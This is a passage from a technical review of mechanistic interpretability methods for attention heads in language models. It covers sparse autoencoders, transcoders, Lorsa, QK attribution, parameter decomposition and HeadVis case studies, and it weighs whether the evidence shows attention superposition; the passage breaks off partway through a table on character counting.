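### Sparse autoencoders on all heads at once

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a hypothesis about the algorithm. It learns a long list of directions $d_m$ and approximates each activation vector $z$ as

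$$z \approx b + \sum_m f_m\, d_m,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths $f_m$ are above zero. A linear map followed by a ReLU computes the strengths from $z$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to attention layers. They concatenated each head's weighted average of values, before multiplication by $W_O$, into one vector. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 12 heads × 64 dimensions = 768 entries.

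Joining the heads' outputs matters because a feature may exist only in their combination. Suppose each of two heads outputs one number, and feature A produces $(1, 1)$ while feature B produces $(1, -1)$. The first head's output is the same for both features, so an autoencoder trained on that head alone can't distinguish them. In the joined vector, the two features are at right angles.

An autoencoder trained on the layer's final output could also find such features, but it wouldn't show which heads they came from. Each direction $d_m$ in the joined vector's space has one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues calculate a head's share of the feature by dividing the length of its slice by the sum of all the slices' lengths. For example, slices of length 0.6 and 0.8 give shares of 43% and 57%.

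These shares depend on an arbitrary scale. If we multiply one head's $W_V$ by 10 and divide its $W_O$ by 10, the network behaves as before, but that head's slice of the equivalent autoencoder direction is ten times as long. Multiplying each slice by the head's $W_O$ before measuring its length would remove this dependence. Kissane and colleagues also use a second measure, which splits a feature's strength on a particular input into contributions from the heads.

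In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's activity with the reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to prediction, compared with replacing it with zeros. The researchers sampled only 30 features in each layer and could interpret 60% to 97% of them. They also inspected the ten features with the largest share for each of the model's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

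A feature may have slices in several heads because the heads have to work together to produce it, or because each head produces the whole feature on different texts. The slices alone can't distinguish these cases. Jermyn and colleagues point out that the heads' contributions to such a feature vary from prompt to prompt. Looking at the contributions on single inputs can help to tell the two cases apart.

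The long list of features doesn't demonstrate superposition either, because the researcher chooses its length. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) makes the general point that the success of such methods doesn't directly test the superposition hypothesis. It also reports that attention layer outputs have low-rank structure, so comparing the number of features with the layer's nominal dimension can be misleading.

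### Multi-token transcoders

An autoencoder describes what arrives at the current token without describing how it got there. The multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues also model the movement between tokens. Each feature $m$ has a strength $a^m_j$ at every position $j$, an output direction $d_m$, and a head-loading vector with one number $\ell^m_h$ for each head. The transcoder's output at position $i$ is

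$$\sum_m d_m \sum_j \Big(\sum_h \ell^m_h A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a^m_j.$$

The sum in brackets is the feature's own attention pattern. It combines the patterns of the original heads, with weights that can be negative. For example, the two heads that handle even and odd distances in the Mess3 processes produce an alternating pattern if their loadings are 1 and −1. The toy model with five attentional features in two heads mixes patterns in the same way.

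Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model and described the results as preliminary. Many features have clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which a single softmax cannot do.

To test whether features are spread over heads, the team trained a second kind of transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. At equal reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first kind. Its features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. This result made the team moderately more confident in attention superposition.

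The comparison is good evidence that useful features combine several heads, but an exact algorithm without superposition would produce the same result. In the Mess3 example, two heads compute two alternatives exactly, one from the sum of their patterns and one from the difference. A transcoder can represent either combination with features that load on both heads. Restricting each feature to one head splits every such feature in two, which doubles the number of active features at the same error. An exact computation spread over four heads could quadruple the number.

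Showing superposition as well would require evidence that the layer has more independent attentional features than its heads can carry exactly. The number of transcoder features isn't such evidence, because each feature has only one output direction. A 64-dimensional head that copies whatever it attends to can carry 64 independent quantities, so a transcoder needs at least 64 features to describe it.

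Jermyn and colleagues observed this kind of splitting in features for induction, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These features often had almost identical head loadings, and they formed clusters that could each represent one behaviour with many output dimensions. Kissane and colleagues also found hundreds of separate induction features in their autoencoders, such as one for predicting "board".

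The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, whatever number of clusters the researchers chose. If behaviours came in two types, narrow skip-trigrams and broad copying, one would expect many small clusters and a few large ones. The researchers suspect that behaviours form a continuum, from moving a single quantity to copying a large part of the stream.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for representations that span layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the joined value vectors of all heads in layers 4 and 10, and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error, which they consider significant evidence of attention representations that cross layers.

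The joint autoencoder's smaller number of features is weaker evidence that heads in the two layers compute something together. Value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, and information often stays in the stream from one layer to the next. If "French text" is present at both layers, two separate autoencoders use a feature each for it, while a joint one needs only one feature. If every feature persisted, the joint autoencoder would need exactly half as many features as the two separate ones combined, even if the heads in the two layers used them for unrelated things.

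### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which learns new attention patterns, whereas transcoders reuse those of the original heads. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with many small heads and is trained to match the original layer's output. Each head reads one number from every token and writes along one direction. At each position, only the heads with the largest outputs contribute.

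Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads, of which 64 are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active. Groups of small heads share query and key matrices to save parameters, so each Pythia layer has only 96 independent attention patterns. In one test, a Lorsa layer left 11.3% of the variation in the original output unexplained. This rose to 12.4% when the query and key matrices were fixed to those of the original heads, so learning new patterns helps a little.

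To find out where each small head comes from, the researchers expressed its output as a combination of the original heads' outputs. They then counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of the small head's output:

| Original heads needed | Approximate share of small heads in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the small heads are spread over several original heads. The main text gives only about 25%, which would match the share that need three or more.

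As with the autoencoders, these shares don't show whether the original heads had to cooperate. One small head predicts "you" by induction and comes almost equally from two original heads, both induction heads, which may be doing the same computation. Having 500 times as many small heads as original ones doesn't demonstrate superposition either, because the researchers chose that number, and because each small head outputs a single number, so any original head that copies many kinds of information gets split up.

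Arithmetic in Llama shows that even these small units may need to be interpreted together. For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

Lorsa has other limitations. Most of its small heads are inactive, and heads that share queries and keys may not be independent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead splits weight matrices into pieces called parameter subcomponents, and a single subcomponent can span several heads.

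### Why does a head attend where it does?

The autoencoders and transcoders take attention patterns as given. QK attribution, introduced by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explains the scores behind them. It first uses sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at both tokens as a sum of features. If feature $m$ has strength $a_m$ at the current token and feature $n$ has strength $b_n$ at the other one, the attention score is

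$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, v_m^T W_{QK}\, v_n,$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features matter most. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another in the next layer.

One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt, the main terms combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the "Sally" token, but only in these heads' attention scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

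A similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" produced two independent interactions. "Mary" at the current token matched "the token after Mary" at the other token, and the features for aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms were weak, so a rank-one QK matrix could not have produced this pattern.

The number of heads one has to change in an intervention can overstate how many normally share a computation. The interventions on "Aunt Sally" required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so.

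In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended more strongly when the stated colour matched the fruit, and another when it didn't. Amplifying the output of just one of these heads could reverse the answer, though amplifying several together had a stronger effect. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to have only these roles. Similarly, heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a visualisation tool.

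QK attribution can show that several heads contribute to one effect and which features guide each of them, but not whether there are more features than dimensions, because it takes the list of features from the autoencoders. It also explains scores rather than the final attention weights, which depend on competition between tokens. In Anthropic's two-head algorithm, for instance, token 0 matters because it draws the second head's attention away from the current token. A researcher who looked only at the current token's score would miss this. The method calculates the scores at all positions, but researchers still have to inspect them manually to find the important competitors.

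Other methods try to learn the matching query and key features directly. Jermyn and colleagues trained pairs in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns using few active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added. Lorsa also performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original heads. Both results suggest that attention patterns often depend on several directions at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* allows for this by splitting the space of queries and keys into low-rank components. In language models, it finds interpretable components for categories of meaning and for binding related items.

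## How can weights be split into parts that cross heads?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe the vectors that pass through a network. Parameter decomposition works on the weights instead. It writes them as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 with three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
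- Minimality: a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- Simplicity: each part uses as little machinery as possible, which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers.

The requirements of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity come from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description is the shortest one that accounts for the data. A description of how the network handles an input has to list the parts in use and specify each one, so its length grows with the number and complexity of those parts. Each requirement also rules out a trivial answer. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one part. Without minimality, every single weight could be a part. Without faithfulness, the parts could form a different network that gives the same outputs.

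None of the requirements involves attention heads. The query matrices of all heads in a layer can be stacked into one tall matrix, with a block of rows for each head. A rank-one part $uv^T$ of this matrix reads one direction $v$ of the residual stream and writes to the queries of every head whose block contains nonzero entries of $u$.

Suppose there are two heads with one-dimensional queries, so that each head has one row. The matrix on the left can be split by row or by column:

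$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If every input is a multiple of $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the split by head needs both parts for each input, while the split by column needs only one. The split by column is then more minimal, and its parts span both heads. If the inputs are multiples of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, each head responds to only one kind of input, and the split by head is better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the data determine whether the parts cross heads.

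### From attributions to adversarial tests

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part is as large as the whole network and can extend over any heads and layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then keeps the $k$ parts with the largest contributions and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. Two penalties push the sum of all parts towards the original weights and keep the rank of each part low.

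The method worked on small networks with known structure. When five features shared two dimensions, it found one part per feature. It also found 100 parts in the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. This is consistent with the later finding that this network probably doesn't compute in superposition, because its inputs usually occur separately, so minimality favours one part per input whatever the neurons do with it.

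Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three faults in this version. Storing many parts, each the size of the network, takes too much memory. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and the results are sensitive to the choice. Gradients often poorly predict what would happen if a part were missing.

Their stochastic version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called parameter subcomponents, of which there can be more than the matrix has dimensions. A subcomponent is causally important on an input if removing it would change the output. A small additional network learns to predict this importance as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then replaces the weight matrix with

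$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T,$$

where it draws each $m_c$ at random between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in place, while one with importance 0 may disappear completely, partly or not at all. Training requires the output to stay the same and penalises high importances, so a subcomponent should get a high value only if the network really needs it.

The stochastic version recovered the five features with almost exactly the right lengths, whereas the attribution-based version had made them about 10% too short. In the 50-neuron network, the attribution-based version had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each input. The stochastic version instead found 50 subcomponents that are always active together and form a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a badly chosen $k$.

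In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic method to a transformer with two one-head attention layers. The model reads a random sequence in which a special token occurs twice, the second time at the end, and must predict the token that followed the first occurrence. This takes two steps, the first performed by a previous-token head and the second by an induction head.

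The decomposition recovered both steps. It needed one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and one for the first head's value matrix. The second head's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The first head's key subcomponent matches each position with the next one. When the researchers withheld positional information from the query, attention to the preceding token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. But this model has only one head per layer, so it can't show whether parts cross heads.

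*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition. It still uses random values of $m_c$, but also searches the permitted range for the values that damage the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

Anthropic's two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams shows why partial removal matters. When the two heads cancel each other, removing both doesn't change the output, so a test that removes all supposedly unused parts together could classify both heads as unused. Removing only one head does change the output, so the stricter test, which includes partial removal, has to count both as important.

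The difference was large when a language model had to predict "her" after "The princess lost". A search without the adversarial test found six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the adversary could switch other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with the adversarial test kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the computations that favour other words.

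The third version also fixes a gap in the simplicity requirement. Two unrelated subcomponents with the same output direction can merge without increasing the rank, because $uv_1^T + uv_2^T = u(v_1+v_2)^T$. To discourage such merges, this version adds a penalty that is larger for subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

### Decomposing a whole language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. Each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. The decomposition splits all 24 weight matrices into subcomponents. About 10,000 of these are ever causally important, with an average of 205 important at each token.

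The training uses five loss terms. Two penalise changes in the output when subcomponents are removed, one for random removal and one for adversarial removal. A third penalises the subcomponents' importance, and a fourth penalises subcomponents that are often important. The last penalises what remains of the weights after all the subcomponents are subtracted.

The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. With all subcomponents in place, the decomposed model has a loss of 2.72. Randomly weakening the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant raises the loss to 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only subcomponents with nonzero importance gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour but misses some of what it learned later.

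The method used about the same number of subcomponents when the researchers varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders split their features more finely when given longer lists. The removal test explains the stable count, because if the method divided one mechanism into many narrow versions and marked only one as important, the adversary could switch the others back on and spoil the output.

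### Three behaviours in one attention layer

The detailed study of attention covers layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. There, the method found 15 subcomponents for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for outputs. Most of the query and key subcomponents have nonzero weights in all six heads.

If $u_c^h$ is the slice of a subcomponent's output vector that belongs to head $h$, the attention score in that head is

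$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big[(u_c^h)^T R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}^h\big]\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents, and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation from the model's rotary position encoding. Only the factor in square brackets depends on the head. A pair of subcomponents therefore reads the same two properties of the text in every head, but each head can respond to them at different distances.

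The first behaviour is attention to the previous token. Query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%, so both matter on almost any text. Their contribution depends mainly on the distance between tokens. For a single pair of query and key dimensions, the factor in brackets is a wave such as $\cos(\omega(d-1))$, which peaks at a distance of $d = 1$. Waves with different speeds $\omega$ can add up to a sharper peak.

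Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Both subcomponents have their largest weights there, but also substantial weights in other heads. When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting just the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores eliminated this attention in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately.

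The heads seem to move different information, since the directions they read from the residual stream overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that spreading the behaviour across heads lets the layer carry more information from the previous token than one head could. The behaviour would then be spread because each head's rank is limited, here to 128, and not because of superposition.

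The second behaviour moves information from earlier syntactic boundaries. It combines the same query subcomponent, 316, with key subcomponent 119, which is causally important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and words like "and". The heads attend to these tokens at different distances:

| Head | Previous token | Syntactic boundary | "It" or "there" before a verb |
|---|---|---|---|
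| 0 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Almost none |
| 1 | Strongest | The current token, if it is a boundary | Almost none |
| 2 | At least weak | Slight, and only very recent | Almost none |
| 3 | At least weak | Certain boundary tokens, usually nearby | Strongest |
| 4 | Little or none | Many tokens back | Almost none |
| 5 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Some |

The evidence for this behaviour comes from the calculated contributions to the attention scores and is less direct than the evidence for the first. Removing subcomponent 316 can't isolate this behaviour, because both depend on that subcomponent.

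The pair also takes part in closing brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. At the position of "<", both key subcomponents, 329 and 119, help layer 1 carry information forward. Removing the layer's relevant output subcomponents at "v" reduced the probability to 0.015. This intervention removes everything the two behaviours deliver there, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

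The third behaviour involves existential phrases, such as "there is a problem", and phrases with an expletive "it", which refers to nothing, such as "it is unusual". Query subcomponent 308 responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It also responds to "is" in "she is", but is usually not causally important in that case because no earlier token activates a matching key. Key subcomponent 218 provides a match at "it", and key subcomponent 485 provides one mainly at "there" and "here", and less so at "it".

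These subcomponents only roughly distinguish the two constructions. Subcomponent 218 is also important in "It is mine", where "it" refers to something, and the pair sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The difference between "it" and "there" is clearer in the values, because one value subcomponent for "there", "where" and "here" tends to be important together with 485 but not with 218.

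This behaviour is also much less spread out than the other two. Subcomponent 308 has most of its weight in head 3, a smaller share in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. The *Paper Summary* by Goodfire, the company that developed the method, gives only the first two behaviours as examples of computations spread across heads.

The three behaviours show that six heads share several functions, but they don't show that the layer needs superposition to perform them. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents could all have orthogonal output directions within the 128 dimensions of a single head. They can form 720 query-key pairs, far more than there are heads, but most pairs may do nothing useful, and a pair isn't necessarily a separate attentional feature.

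### The model's units or the method's?

A subcomponent can have weight in all six heads without being one computation that the heads perform together. The method doesn't penalize spreading weight over heads, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats nonzero weights as only weak evidence of a shared computation. A weight's size can also mislead because, like the heads' shares of an autoencoder feature, it depends on an arbitrary scale. The interaction between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent is a better measure because the scale cancels.

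The removal experiments are stronger evidence, but they don't rule out that, for the first behaviour, several heads learned separately to attend to nearby tokens. Each head would need a query that hardly depends on the text, and they could all get one by reading the same nearly constant direction $v$ of the residual stream. Their separate parts $u^1v^T$, $u^2v^T$ and so on would then add up to a single rank-one matrix. Minimality favours counting this matrix as one subcomponent instead of several, and removing it would affect all the heads at once.

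One could test this by training a decomposition in which each query or key subcomponent may use only one head, as Jermyn and colleagues did with transcoders. If this decomposition needed many more subcomponents than an unrestricted one for text-dependent behaviours, the heads would at least share more than a constant input.

Parts that are always active together cause a related problem. In a toy network that contains a two-dimensional identity matrix, the stochastic method correctly finds two subcomponents that sum to that matrix. But infinitely many pairs have the same sum, just as two heads with the same attention pattern can split the sum of their OV matrices in many ways. If the network needs both subcomponents on every input, minimality can't distinguish between these pairs. Only the sum is meaningful, so how each subcomponent is spread across heads is arbitrary.

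The researchers therefore group subcomponents into larger parts, again by minimising description length. Their procedure groups subcomponents only when they are important at the same token, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different positions, as in an induction head. In their analysis of attention, they matched queries with keys by hand.

Repeating the decomposition from another random start shows which parts are stable. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that two full decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model agreed only moderately. When Vigouroux and Sharkey matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the directions $v$ that subcomponents read and 0.48 for the directions $u$ that they write. Some disagreement is expected, since parts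 that always act together can be divided in more than one way.

They also ran their own version of the method on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and the two runs agreed much better. The directions that query and key subcomponents write were the least consistent, and these directions also determine how the subcomponents are spread over heads. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that queries and keys can drift together without changing the attention scores. A rotation within each head would leave the head's share of a subcomponent unchanged, so the inconsistent directions alone don't show that the shares are unstable.

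Their results also show how much the parts depend on the data. The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, but the targeted one needs only 77. The method can merge two mechanisms that are always active together on the chosen prompts.

Decomposition can miss redundant heads. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model with two attention layers, either of which could copy a token without the other. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents because the output stayed correct without them. If two heads in a language model do the same work, the method might mark one as unnecessary.

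Description length doesn't remove these ambiguities, because the method doesn't measure it directly. The goal is a short description of the whole computation, including its nonlinear steps, but the method limits the rank of each subcomponent and how often it is important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls these measures proxies and acknowledges there is no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

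It is also unclear how strict the removal test should be. The divergence between the decomposed and original models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of subcomponents to remove, but 25 after 160 steps. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are very important. But complete robustness may not be desirable, since an adversary can add up the small interference from many unused parts until it changes the output.

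### Larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix in one piece. In a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside the embedding, they found 248 subcomponents for the same two prompts. Two of these were in the value matrix of an attention layer, where they carry information from "numpy" or "pandas" to the last token. They swapped the output directions of these two subcomponents, and of another two in an MLP layer. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training doesn't optimise for such swaps, so their success is evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something the model uses.

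Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, are more critical. They applied the adversarial method to single matrices of three models. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importances, as the method's developers recommend, did not raise the scores for the two larger models much above chance.

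Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the training signal, which has to pass through all the later layers. Their alternative trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output and ties each of them to a feature of the activations. The judge's scores rose to 68%, 62% and 57%. The alternative doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original weights or to withstand adversarial removal, so its parts may be easier to interpret but less faithful to the weights.

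They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and looked for the circuit that finds the unrepeated name in a sentence. Removing one query and one key subcomponent from a head known to take part in this task largely suppressed the attention pattern the head uses for it. The analysis starts from heads that earlier research had identified, so it adds detail about what happens inside them but doesn't test whether the same parts extend to other heads.

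## What do attention heads in large language models turn out to do?

Parameter decomposition starts from a layer's weights and ignores the boundaries between heads. Researchers can also start from a single head and try to work out everything it does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this in *HeadVis* for several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Their tool, also called HeadVis, finds the passages where a head is most active and shows where the head attends in them and which features contribute to its attention scores and output.

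A head for poetry is one of the easier cases, and it works like an induction head with looser matching. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and copies that line break. An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam", but this head matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

### A head with three jobs

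Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps measure line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also attends from the second token to the first in years from 1000 to 1999, which Haiku's tokenizer splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". They found that it attends between the parts of long words too, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

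Pairs of tokens that look different to a reader might still produce similar queries and keys. Luger and colleagues therefore plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs with the largest outputs, each set along the directions in which it varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat such plots only as a first check because the directions with the most variation do not necessarily affect attention.

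A list of behaviours doesn't fully predict what the head will do. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor its features had suggested this limit.

### One job in many forms

Kamath and colleagues found another head by studying multiple-choice questions, such as when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature is active on 1945. It matches a feature at the end of the prompt that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and the head then copies the letter of the correct option.

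The passages on which this answer-selection head is most active include sentiment classification and dialogues between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, one feature marks some earlier content as relevant, another indicates that the model is about to produce matching content, and the head copies what it attends to. But the features differ from case to case, so the head could have one general function or many specific ones that follow the same template.

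Plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs doesn't show whether it has one job or several, because they form one continuous cloud without clusters. The features give some evidence for a single job. Those that mark content as relevant are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. For example, the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are orthogonal, but a key that adds the two coordinates is 1 for both. When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the most similar features were all about years.

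The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, which is to identify what the text is about to mention and copy it. They aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a handful of examples and can't describe the job precisely enough to test their guess on the rest. If they are right, the job may need a high-rank head, since copying many kinds of content takes many output directions.

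A comment on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes how one job can look like several. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics might call a direction polysemantic because it responds to both heat and the mixing of two gases, although it tracks entropy. Heads that check whether a statement is plausible may be a similar case. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that distinguish a yellow banana from a red one also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

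### A country and the cities outside it

The fourth head in the HeadVis study, from the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams. Surprisingly, from "Madrid" it attends more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities.

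The head's weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, that similarity is −0.47, while the country's similarity to foreign cities is about zero. The head therefore gives the country's own cities low scores, which leaves more attention for the foreign city. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

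The pattern accounts for only part of what the head does. Many of the passages that activate the head strongly don't fit it, and some aren't about places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head puts 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the "a".

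Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With the other African countries, however, the median was only 0.27, so being a different country can't be the only reason for the strong attention from "Ivory". The example also shows that a head's attention can look meaningless until one knows what an earlier head wrote. The two heads work in sequence here, rather than sharing a computation within one layer.

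### Many output directions or one

The line-width head has three jobs, but this alone doesn't imply superposition. When a head attends to a token, it writes $W_{OV}x_j$, so different tokens can produce outputs in different directions. Suppose the "1" in a year produces $(1, 0)$ and "interpret" produces $(0, 1)$. A later layer can read the first coordinate for years and the second for words, without using any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head, because its behaviours might also be spread over other heads. One could test this by building three heads that each do one of the jobs and checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's.

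They argue that a neuron can't do the same. A neuron always writes along one fixed direction, scaled by its activation. If it responds equally to years and split words, its output is the same for both, and other neurons have to resolve the ambiguity. They call this "superposition by definition".

Chan's examples show that this conclusion depends on the definition. Suppose two features have non-negative strengths $a$ and $b$, and two ReLU neurons compute $a+b$ and $a$. The first neuron is polysemantic, and a later layer needs both neurons to recover $b = (a+b) - a$. But the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions and the layer can recover both exactly at any strength. The neurons in Chan's multiplication network also make sense only in combination, although nothing there is in superposition.

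Chan also observed this in small networks trained to compute absolute values or the AND of pairs of inputs. The networks had enough neurons for a zero-error solution in which each neuron has one function, but they tended to learn polysemantic solutions, even when Chan made them wide enough to reach zero error reliably.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't always need other neurons either. In Anthropic's example from January 2024, a single neuron represents three mutually exclusive features by the values 1, 2 and 3, and the output scores can separate them. So the comparison in *HeadVis* holds in a weaker form, which is that a head can easily keep unrelated jobs apart by itself, while a neuron usually needs other neurons to do so. Using several neurons this way counts as superposition only if the term covers any spreading over several units, not just having more features than dimensions.

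### Counting characters with several heads

The line-width head is part of a larger mechanism that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out in detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit because it would add ten characters, including its space and full stop. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

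To tell whether the next word fits on the current line, the model has to count the characters already on the line, subtract that count from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the word. None of these numbers are in its input, because it receives tokens, not characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing only the six-dimensional part for one count with the part for another changed whether Haiku broke the line.

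Storing a count along a curve avoids two problems with a straight line, though a line would be simpler and one head could produce it. On a line, 150 points must either lie very close together or extend very far. A dot product with a fixed vector also rises or falls steadily along a line, so it can't pick out a count in the middle.

Several heads can produce a curve from straight pieces. Suppose one head's output moves from 0 to 1 along the first axis over the first ten tokens of a line, and another's moves from 0 to 1 along the second axis over the next ten:

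| Tokens since line break | First head | Second head | Sum | Dot product of sum with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
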